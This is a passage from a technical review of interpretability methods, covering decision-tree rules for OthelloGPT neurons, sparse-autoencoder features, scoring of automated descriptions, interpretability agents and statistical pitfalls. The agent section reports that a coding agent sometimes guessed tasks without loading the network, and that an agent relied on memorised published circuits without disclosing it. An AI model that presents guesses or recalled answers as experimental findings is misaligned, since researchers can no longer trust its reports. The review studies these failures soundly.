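| D1 is theirs, C0 is empty, E2 is theirs, F3 is not mine | 0.2 |
| D1 is theirs, C0 is empty, E2 is not theirs, E2 is empty | 0.1 |
| D1 is theirs, C0 is empty, E2 is not theirs, E2 is not empty | 2.2 |

The first step is to decide which leaves count as on. For regression trees, Singh and colleagues used Otsu's method, which picks the cutoff that makes the values on each side as similar as possible. Here the cutoff falls between 0.2 and 1.8, so two leaves are on. The path to each is an AND of four conditions, and the neuron's rule is the OR of the two paths.

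The software then simplifies the conditions. A square that is neither theirs nor empty must be mine, so the last path becomes "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine". The other path is "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is theirs AND F3 is mine". Together, they mean that the neuron is active when the player can move to C0 by trapping one or two discs on this diagonal. The software produces these rules, but a person who knows Othello has to recognise that they describe a legal move.

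An analyst can also search from board patterns to neurons. Singh and colleagues' tool takes a query such as "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine" and returns every neuron whose rule is true for it.

A tree only describes when a neuron is active, so the analyst still has to find out what the neuron writes into the residual stream. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons whose trees best matched "G2 was flipped". Two of them wrote "G2 is theirs", as expected, but the other two had different functions related to G2.

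### How many neurons the trees describe

In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had an R-squared above 0.7. Singh and colleagues round this to "roughly half". The cutoff is fairly generous, since a tree can pass it while leaving almost 30% of the variation in the neuron's activation unexplained. The neurons that trees fit well were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where earlier work had located the prediction of legal moves.

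The trees did better than two simpler methods given the same 320 questions, with higher R-squared scores than Lasso and higher F1 scores than RIPPER. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, so it predicts an activation from a weighted sum of a few answers. RIPPER learns a list of AND rules for when a neuron is on and prunes each rule to avoid fitting noise.

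In a separate check, Singh and colleagues compared each neuron's input weights with the probe directions for each square to see which squares should affect it most. They then counted how many of these each method had also picked out. Trees again had the largest overlap, which makes it less likely that they were relying on squares that are merely correlated with the right ones.

### Replacing and removing neurons

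Singh and colleagues next replaced every neuron above the 0.7 cutoff with its tree's output, one layer after another. They left out layer 7, which seems to clean up the final output and is hard to describe with simple rules. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, and its output probabilities changed little.

Setting the same neurons to zero or to their average activation sharply reduced performance, especially in layers 5 and 6. The average is the milder substitute, but it is the same for every board position, so the trees' better result shows that they preserve variation the model's performance depends on.

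This is close to Palumbo and colleagues' replaceability tests, but it covers only part of the network. The neurons with poor trees kept running as normal and may have corrected some of the trees' errors. Legal-move accuracy is also easy to score well on, as the next experiment showed.

### Ablating the neurons for one pattern

If a rule is right, removing its neurons should affect only the moves the rule covers. Singh and colleagues tested this on each of the 60 playable squares. For each square, they chose two three-square patterns that each make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. The patterns were equally far from the centre, and they randomly made one the target and the other the control.

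The researchers looked up the neurons whose rules matched the target pattern and set their activations to zero. They did this in positions from 500 games, first where only the target pattern was present and then where only the control pattern was. They zeroed the same neurons in both cases, so a larger effect on the target positions would support the rules.

The table shows the results for all 60 squares and for the 48 outside the middle 4 × 4 block. The last three rows show the share of positions in which the move's probability fell below 10%, 5% or 1% of its original value. Each ratio is the target figure divided by the control figure.

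| Measure | Target (60) | Control (60) | Ratio (60) | Target (48) | Control (48) | Ratio (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 2.2 | 1.854 | 0.682 | 2.7 |
| Fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 1.8 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 2.0 |
| Fall in legal-move accuracy | 0.0059 | 0.0030 | 2.0 | 0.0016 | 0.00065 | 2.5 |
| Below 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 3.1 | 34.4% | 7.9% | 4.4 |
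| Below 5% of original | 19.1% | 6.2% | 3.1 | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| Below 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 3.9 | 7.7% | 0.76% | 10.1 |

The abstract calls the effect "approximately 5-10 fold stronger" for the target patterns. Only the last three rows for the 48 squares match that figure. Across all 60 squares, no ratio reaches 4, and the average fall in probability was about twice as large for the target as for the control. Singh and colleagues left out the 12 central squares after finding poor results there. They think these squares share more of their neurons, which may be true, but the higher ratios come from a selection made after seeing the data.

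The ablation affected the target patterns more than the control patterns by every measure, so the rules have picked out neurons that matter for the target patterns. But in about two-thirds of target positions outside the centre, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways of predicting these moves that they have not found. The ablation may have affected the control patterns because a neuron's rule is an OR and may cover several ways of making the same move legal.

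Legal-move accuracy barely changed because the logits of legal moves start far above those of illegal ones. In one example, the ablation lowered the logit of a move to D1 from 8.56 to 4.05, but illegal moves were at about 2.19, so the prediction still counted as correct.

### Where a depth-4 tree falls short

The decision tree fitted to a neuron can be poor even when the neuron follows a simple rule exactly. The table below gives the best scores that different methods could reach on four invented neurons, assuming the inputs are independent and each is true half the time. The linear model has no penalty, so Lasso would score slightly lower.

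| What the neuron computes | R-squared, depth-4 tree | R-squared, linear model | F1, depth-4 on/off tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of three inputs | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| AND of five inputs | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Number of true inputs out of ten | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Majority of five inputs | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Trees suit Othello because the shortest pattern that makes a move legal is an AND of three conditions (first row), which a linear model can only approximate by adding up weights.

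A depth-4 tree can test only four conditions along any path, so it cannot represent an AND of five. For example, a neuron that detects three discs trapped on a diagonal depends on five conditions: an empty square, three of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. The tree has to leave one out, so its best leaf mixes positions where the neuron is on with positions where it is off. Calling that leaf "on" gives perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. The neuron would miss the 0.7 cutoff on both scores despite following an exact rule. Singh and colleagues mention five-condition ANDs as a limitation.

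**Graded quantities.** A neuron's activation may rise with the number of discs on the board. In a 2024 study of OthelloGPT, Lin and colleagues found neurons that respond mostly to how far the game has progressed. None of the 320 questions is about a total, so a tree has to estimate it from at most four squares. The on/off score doesn't reveal this failure. The counting neuron in the table is above 10% of its maximum in 99% of cases, so a tree that always predicts "on" has an F1 of 0.99. Two warning signs are a high F1 with a low R-squared and a Lasso fit that beats the tree.

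A majority vote of five inputs is true if at least three are true. A tree can stop as soon as it has found three true or three false inputs. Ten orders of answers end with a third "true" and ten end with a third "false", so the tree needs 20 leaves. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) notes that the base-2 logarithm of a tree's size cannot exceed its depth, so a depth-4 tree can have at most 16 leaves. After four questions, the count is tied at two each in 6 of 16 equally likely cases, and the tree has to guess. The resulting F1 is fairly high at 0.84, but the R-squared of 0.63 is below the cutoff.

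Several trees can represent a vote more easily than one. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees in a Random Forest* (2023) shows how to write a majority of five inputs as a majority vote among three trees. The three-tree version is less useful for interpretation because a person has to understand each tree and how they combine.

A low score therefore doesn't show that a neuron has no rule. Deeper trees would fit the five-condition AND and the majority, though their descriptions would be longer, while a tree for a counting neuron needs a question about the count. Singh and colleagues point out that trees fitted to one neuron at a time could miss a computation spread over several.

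### Is OthelloGPT a bag of heuristics?

There are two separate questions about OthelloGPT. One is whether it represents the board, and the other is how it works the board out.

The evidence that the model represents the board is fairly strong. Changing its activations along the probe directions changes which moves it predicts. When Singh and colleagues removed these directions after layer 5 and trained new probes, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels. This suggests that the model has no second linear copy of the board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained transformers on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules and found that a probe trained on one game could steer predictions in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe.

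Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that the models' internal representations could be closely aligned. They conclude that the models learn the layout of the board. However, this depends on the training data. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues in which a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games treated the same board differently depending on the moves that had led to it, while a version trained on random games did not have this problem.

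Lin and colleagues addressed the second question and concluded that OthelloGPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron in layer 1, for example, follows the rule "if A4 was just played AND B4 is occupied AND C4 is occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and other components have to correct it. It also doesn't hold when shifted to other parts of the board, whereas a general procedure for flipping discs would. In later layers, Lin and colleagues found neurons that detect the patterns that make a particular move legal.

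The design of a transformer makes it plausible that the model uses local rules to find the board. Each layer can only read what earlier layers have written. If the model replayed the game move by move and completed one board in layer 5, layer 1 couldn't use that board to start on the next one. With eight layers and up to 60 moves, the model has to do much of the work in parallel.

A large collection of local rules could still be an algorithm if a short description generates all of them. For example, a program that checks every square and direction with one short loop would look like hundreds of separate checks if a computer ran them all at once. The layer 1 rule suggests that no short description generates the rules here, but it is only one example.

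Singh and colleagues' trees support the local-rule reading for legal moves, which the model mostly computes in layers 5 and 6. They support it much less in the earlier layers, where the model computes which discs have flipped. Maar tested the flip computation directly in 2025. He defined each rule by a disc at the end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip, then found neurons that were more active when each rule applied. In a few cases, a single neuron seemed to cause the flip.

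Maar then kept only the neurons whose rules applied to the current move and set all the others to their average activation. If the rules were right, the model should still have flipped the correct discs. It did no better than when he set every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where many neurons matched a rule and so kept their original activations. He considers this only mild evidence against neuron-level rules because he tested just one family of them and could not rule out a bug in his code.

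Maar also found that attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. This works roughly like a weighted average, which is hard to write as an OR of ANDs. Singh and colleagues cite it as a mechanism outside the scope of their trees. OthelloGPT may therefore use local rules to check whether a move is legal and a more distributed process to track who owns each disc.

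### Fitting trees to learned features

A decision tree will fit a neuron poorly if the neuron responds to several unrelated things, even if each of them has a simple rule. Zhang's (2026) master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore fitted trees to learned features. The model was a six-layer transformer trained on a 6 × 6 board, with a legal-move accuracy of 99.62%. Zhang trained SAEs on its residual stream and transcoders on its MLPs. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe what the MLP computes. Accuracy stayed above 99.2% with either the SAEs or the transcoders in place.

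The trees could choose from about 700 yes/no questions, including ones about the last six moves, the number of discs and the stage of the game, and could be up to ten questions deep. Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best tree if none scored that high. The table shows the share of features above two cutoffs, calculated from Zhang's counts.

| Layer | Transcoder, F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.90 | SAE, F1 > 0.99 | SAE, F1 > 0.90 |
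|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang concludes that features become less interpretable in later layers. The share of features with nearly perfect trees falls at every layer, but at the lower cutoff the share rises again in the last two layers for transcoder features and peaks in the middle layers for SAE features. The lower cutoff is a weak test of readability, though, since Zhang notes that most of the layer 5 trees scoring above 0.90 are too deep and complex for a person to understand. The scores also come from samples with equal numbers of active and inactive examples, which inflates precision.

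This seems to contradict Singh and colleagues, whose trees worked best in layers 5 and 6 of 8. The two studies differ in almost everything, including the model, the units and the score. Many of Zhang's best early features record only whether a certain square has been played. One example from layer 0 is "the sequence does not contain position 8". These features score well partly because Zhang included questions about the game's history.

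Zhang also attributes Singh and colleagues' lower scores to neurons that mix several features, and says that sparse features raise the ceiling from an R-squared of about 0.8 to an F1 above 0.99. But R-squared and F1 measure different things, as the counting neuron shows, and Zhang's trees were deeper and had more than twice as many questions. One transcoder feature in layer 1 has the rule "at least 28 discs AND fewer than three legal moves", with an F1 of 0.96. This on/off rule doesn't capture the rise in the feature's activation from 0.9 to 11 near the end of the game. Fitting the same trees to the 6 × 6 model's own neurons would show how much the sparse features help.

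To find out whether low scores came from the trees or the questions, Zhang compared single trees with random forests, which combine the votes of 100 trees. If only the forest does well, the questions are adequate but one tree is too simple. If both do badly, a question is probably missing.

| Result | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Both have an F1 above 0.9 | 70.9% | 70.3% |
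| Only the forest does | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither does | 13.1% | 20.0% |

Zhang concludes that missing questions are the main problem, but for transcoder features the two kinds of failure were about equally common. The first row is also hard to reconcile with Zhang's layer-by-layer counts, in which single trees exceeded 0.9 for only 67% of transcoder features and 50% of SAE features overall. The forest comparison may have used a different test sample, but the thesis doesn't explain the discrepancy.

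Interventions on individual features gave clearer results. In one position, Zhang swapped the activations of two layer 0 features, "the move is 32" and "the move is 18". The probability of a move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, while the probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. All six of Zhang's interventions used the same game, so they show that these features can control the model's predictions, but not how reliably.

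The features with nearly perfect rules are also not necessarily the ones the model's accuracy depends on. Zhang removed the least active transcoder features from each layer until accuracy began to fall. Of the features that remained, 150 of 291 in layer 0 had rules with an F1 above 0.99, compared with only 2 of 800 in layer 5.

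## Supplying the concepts and hypotheses without a person

Ordinary text has no equivalent of the Othello board, from which Singh and colleagues drew 320 questions for their decision trees. An analyst could ask whether each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary appears earlier in the text, but no single question of this kind covers all Canadian cities. A tree would need separate tests for Montreal, Toronto, Vancouver and the rest, and a depth limit of four allows at most four tests on any path.

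The vocabulary problem is that a rule learner can combine the questions on its list but can't add new ones. A missing question is also easy to overlook, because the tree it learns may use a substitute. Suppose a neuron responds to French, and the list has a question about accented letters but none about language. The tree will score well on a mixture of English and French texts, but it will wrongly predict that the neuron is active on Spanish.

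Researchers have tried to replace the hand-written list with features that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder learns, with descriptions that a language model writes, and with agents that propose and test their own hypotheses.

### Learned features as questions

The trees for OthelloGPT worked about as well when probes supplied the board state, so a tree's inputs can come from the model's own activations. But training those probes required correctly labelled boards. An SAE or transcoder learns its features without labels, and a tree can test whether each feature is active at the current token.

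To explain an MLP neuron this way, an analyst would run the model on many texts and record which features are active in the MLP's input. The features at the current token are enough, because an MLP reads only one position at a time. The fitting algorithm would then build a tree as before, but with a dictionary of 24,576 features, it would compare 24,576 questions at each split instead of 320. A finished path might be "feature 812 is active AND feature 9,004 is not". Friedman and colleagues' attention rules have the same form, and with both methods someone still has to find out what each feature stands for.

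A researcher working alone on a small OthelloGPT found signs that a model's learned features do fit together like a tree. The model has three layers and 600,000 parameters, and it predicts a legal move on a 6 × 6 board 99.3% of the time. After training SAEs on the attention layers and transcoders on the MLPs, the researcher linked the features using only their weights. For an MLP feature $f$ and an earlier feature $u$, the strength of the link is

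$$R(f,u) = e_f \cdot d_u,$$

where $d_u$ is the direction that $u$ writes and $e_f$ is the direction that $f$ detects.

The researcher then followed the strongest links back from the output for square A1. One feature in the middle layer is active when A1 is empty, A2 holds an opponent's piece and A3 holds one of the current player's. Another detects the same pattern on A1, B1 and C1. Both feed a feature in the last layer that is generally active when A1 is a legal move, so the graph contains an OR of ANDs, though no one had fitted a rule of that form. Features that detect an occupied A1 lower the output for that move.

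The study was preliminary, mainly traced one square and included no interventions. Like Friedman and colleagues' weight-based ranking, its method could also favour pairs of features that are never active together, although the researcher checked for this in part of the graph. A person still had to identify the features by averaging the boards on which each was active. Text can't be averaged this way, so someone has to read examples instead.

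### Whether two dictionaries agree

Rules made from learned features are only as stable as the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 both for the directions the features detect and for those they write.

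Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Even across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Some of the features that didn't reappear were easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to short fragments inside words. A tree that needed the citation feature could have used it with one seed but not the other.

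Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the directions that features write.

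Many features in the GPT-2 study reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned substrings more often (39% against 11%). Switching off a set of unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

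The unstable features were more than noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Only the axes within that region seemed to differ between SAEs, so an analyst could reproduce the region but not the individual questions. Gerasimov and colleagues partly solved this by pooling features from several runs, keeping those that recurred most often and building a new SAE from them. After brief tuning, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

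### What dictionaries leave out

Agreement between seeds doesn't show that a dictionary is complete, because every run could miss the same features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how many known features SAEs recover from artificial activations, each made by adding a few of 3,200 features. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and the right average number of active features. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so a rule about a rare concept would probably lack the feature it needs to check.

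Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the weights at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and normal ones scored 0.90. The mildest restriction still left plenty of room to learn. It only required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which lets it reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. But if the two kinds of SAE score almost the same, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

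Reconstruction scores can also hide large gaps. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines models in which a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the activations. An SAE can get an excellent score by reproducing that direction and little else. If the direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost exactly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained share. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor is about 890. The SAEs left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models in the paper, the latter figure ranged from 12% to 33%.

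General-purpose SAEs may miss some specialised concepts. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on a single domain explained about 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs for the same models. Larger dictionaries may not eliminate SAE error, because *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the error seems to level off above zero as dictionaries grow.

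### Descriptions written by a language model

A feature is useful in a readable rule only if it has a description. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced an automated way to write and score descriptions. One language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. To score the description, a second model uses it to try to predict when the feature is active, without access to the activations. Researchers now use several versions of this scoring step.

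| Score | What the second model does |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token, for comparison with the real activations |
| Detection | Decides which texts activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description |
| Purity | Grades how well texts fit the description, to check whether the strongest activations have the best fit |
| Generation | Writes new texts that should activate the feature |

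*Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that these scores catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on the names of Canadian cities. The description "place names" is too broad, but it could still score well on detection, because it covers all the active texts and most random texts contain no place name. It would score badly on generation, because the second model might write about Paris. The description "Montreal" is too narrow. It would score well on generation, because every generated text would activate the feature, but badly on detection, because it would miss the texts about Toronto. None of these scores measures the feature's effect on the model's output, which requires an intervention.

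A single description may also be the wrong format. *SAGE* (2025) points out that many SAE features still respond to several distinct patterns.

### How description scores mislead

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores depend on arbitrary choices. They described and scored features from two models while changing the source of the texts, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

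They also measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean every feature kept its score when the conditions changed. With a new random sample from the same source, reliability was around 0 for simulation and purity and at most 0.35 for the other scores. When the description was reworded, simulation and detection scores changed little, but the reliability of fuzzing was only about 0.25.

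Average scores stayed fairly stable, so this problem is easy to miss when comparing whole dictionaries. It matters more when someone selects individual features for a list of questions. For simulation, detection and purity scores, the top ten features on one random sample overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict.

The test examples can also give away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, analysed stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their descriptions. Neuronpedia had cut each active example to 17 tokens, usually with the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description at all, had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%. The language models that had read the descriptions reached 83.8%.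 (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active examples and the accuracy on inactive ones.)

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in the inactive examples were placed at random, the rule would score 88.0%. A simpler rule that only counted the marks avoids this uncertainty and scored 96.9%. The language models may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely followed the mark's position in the few examples where it pointed to the wrong answer.

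Chen then used texts cut at random places, so that position would not help the predictions, and had Jev, a commercial model, predict the activations of 49 features from their descriptions. The correlation with the real activations was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features. The descriptions therefore contained information about the activations, though this correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without the description.

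### An agent's experiments, step by step

An agent is a language model that can run code and use the results to decide what to do next, so it can test and revise a description instead of only scoring it. *SAGE* and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) present agents that do this for SAE features. Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, works on the heads and MLPs of a known circuit.

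One of HyVE's test models outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE analyses the model's first MLP as follows.

1. **Observe.** HyVE writes and runs code to inspect the MLP's activations. It finds that the size of the output differs between "x" and other tokens.
2. **Propose.** It suggests that the MLP detects whether a token is "x".
3. **Test.** It plans an experiment and states which result would refute the claim. Here it plans to exchange the MLP's activations between "x" and other tokens, and predicts that the output will change as if the tokens themselves had changed.
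4. **Revise.** If the result refutes the claim, HyVE records this and proposes another, up to three per component. If none passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer.

After finishing every component, HyVE infers what the whole circuit does. It was right for 83% of the 84 test circuits with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its language model and 63% with GPT-5.4. Leaving out the testing step lowered accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the language model.

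An agent can give a correct answer without doing the experiments needed to support it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the tasks as accurately as HyVE did with the same language model. But it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases, and in four others it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

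Success on the small test circuits also didn't predict success on a real language model. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on ten components that an earlier study had linked to adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Human judges rated eight of the descriptions correct when HyVE used Claude Sonnet 4.6, six with GPT-5.4, and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though ten components are too few for a firm ranking. Gemini often inferred causation from a correlation between a component's activity and the answer, a mistake that an intervention should have caught.

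### Searching a dictionary for a concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten agents could find the feature that matches a given concept, such as Portuguese text, in an SAE with 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B-IT. For each of 20 concepts, each agent wrote its own test texts, saw which features were active and submitted one feature. The benchmark compared the results with features that human experts had chosen.

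| Measure | Best agent | Experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Activation: separates texts about the concept from others | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Rank: how strongly the feature is active, relative to the experts' feature | 75.4 | 100 |
| Steering: amplifying the feature makes the model express the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of all three | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The best scores in the table come from different agents. Kimi K3 had the highest average, closely followed by Claude Opus 5.

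The agents often designed good tests but misread the results. Opus 5 interpreted its test for a "cat" feature correctly, but not its test for a Portuguese one. Its candidate feature for "cat" had an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer" (44.0) and "Catalytic converter" (24.5), correctly concluded that it detects the letters "cat", and chose another. For Portuguese, Opus 5 compared the same sentence in three languages, but then submitted a feature that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Amplifying this feature did not make the model write Portuguese.

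The average score partly measures whether an agent finds the same feature as the experts. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a different feature, which separated the texts perfectly and scored slightly higher on steering than the experts' choice (88.8 against 85.0). Sol's feature still averaged only 64.2, because its Rank score was 3.97. The Rank formula is $200\,r_{exp}/(r_f + r_{exp})$, where $r_f$ and $r_{exp}$ are the average positions of the submitted feature and the experts' feature when all features are ordered by activation. A score of 3.97 means Sol's feature was about 49 times further down the list. A weakly active feature could still work well as a yes/no question in a decision tree.

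Tan and colleagues chose all 20 concepts, so these agents did not have to supply them. Khan and colleagues likewise chose the circuits for HyVE.

### Memorised findings

One way to evaluate an agent on a real model is to compare its answers with published ones. Haklay and colleagues did this for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, using six published circuit analyses. In each round, the agent read its latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. It averaged 14 tool calls per component.

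The agent's conclusions agreed with the published analyses fairly well, but hardly more than those of a much simpler system in which the same language model received a fixed set of results and answered once. The comparison did not count the agent's tests of its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence, which the simpler system could not run.

The language model had clearly memorised the IOI circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked about it without giving any experimental results, the model listed groups of heads with their layer and head numbers and described what each group does. GPT-5, which they used to judge the agent's answers, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. The memorisation was hard to notice from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task and usually didn't use the published terms. Even for a circuit it did not claim to know, the model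 could guess a mechanism much like the published one.

To test whether the agent was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly rearranged ones. Accuracy on IOI changed little until the random share passed about 70%, then fell sharply. The agent must therefore have used the results to some extent, since noise would not have affected answers drawn from memory alone. Moderate noise may have had little effect because the agent filled the gaps from memory, or because it could still see the pattern.

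Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of memorisation by using artificial circuits and leaving out the IOI tasks. Haklay and colleagues tried a check that needs no known answer. If two heads that an agent groups together do have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, groups of heads from the published analyses scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The check can show that heads belong together, but not that the agent has described their function correctly.

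### A thousand concepts and 36,864 neurons

Automation makes it cheap to try many concepts, and some will match a neuron by chance. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Suppose a tool tests 1,000 candidate concepts on every neuron, and each test has a 1% chance of reporting a match where there is none. If none of the concepts really matches any neuron, the expected number of spurious matches is

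$$1{,}000 \times 36{,}864 \times 0.01 = 368{,}640.$$

That is about ten false matches per neuron. If the tests are independent, the chance that a neuron has no false match is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so only one or two neurons in the model would have none. An analyst would almost certainly find a concept that seemed to explain any given neuron.

Held-out data removes most of these matches, because the tool keeps only matches that pass again on a new, independent set of texts. Suppose there are also 1,000 real matches, and each test detects 90% of them.

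| Matches that pass | Spurious | Real | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | about 369,000 | 900 | 0.2% |
| Second test, on new texts | about 3,700 | 810 | 18% |
| Third test, on new texts | about 37 | 729 | 95% |

Another option is a stricter threshold, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false match by the number of tests. For a 5% chance, each of the 36.9 million tests would need a p-value below about $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$. The smallest correlation that would pass is about 0.34 with 300 independent texts and about 0.06 with 10,000. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in the neuron's activation, so the tool also needs a minimum for how well a concept predicts the neuron, such as an F1 cutoff.

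*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. The paper reproduces the effect with BERT, an older language model, using random weights. Without a correction, some of the model's activations were significantly correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. A correction would remove these matches, but a simple classifier trained on the same random network could also predict sentiment better than chance. The paper therefore recommends also running the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If a concept matches the copy's neurons just as well, the match is little evidence of what the trained network has learned.

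None of these checks can separate two concepts that always occur together. The neuron that responds to French would also match "contains an accented letter" on every new sample of English and French texts. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to change one without the other, for example by removing the accents from the French texts. The analyst still needs ablation or patching to find out whether the model uses the neuron.

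Each time an agent revises a hypothesis, it adds another test. HyVE can try three hypotheses per component. If all three are wrong, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers, who otherwise wouldn't know how many attempts came before the hypothesis that passed.

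## Extracting a program for the whole model

Attention rules and decision trees each describe one component at a time. To explain a whole model, an analyst also has to work out how one component's output becomes the next one's input, as Palumbo and colleagues did by hand for their 2-SAT network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) automated this step for small transformers. Its software rewrites the entire network as a program, deletes the lines that make little difference, and tries to replace the remaining learned numbers with readable operations.

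Circuits usually depend on the length of the input, which is one reason to want a program instead. In a circuit for copying a ten-item list, the output needs connections to all ten positions, because the next item could be at any of them, and an eleventh item would need another connection. A program can cover every length with one instruction, such as "find the earlier copy of the current token and take the token after it".

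### A programming language for transformers

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language for describing what a transformer can compute. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) reports that Lindner and colleagues then built Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights.

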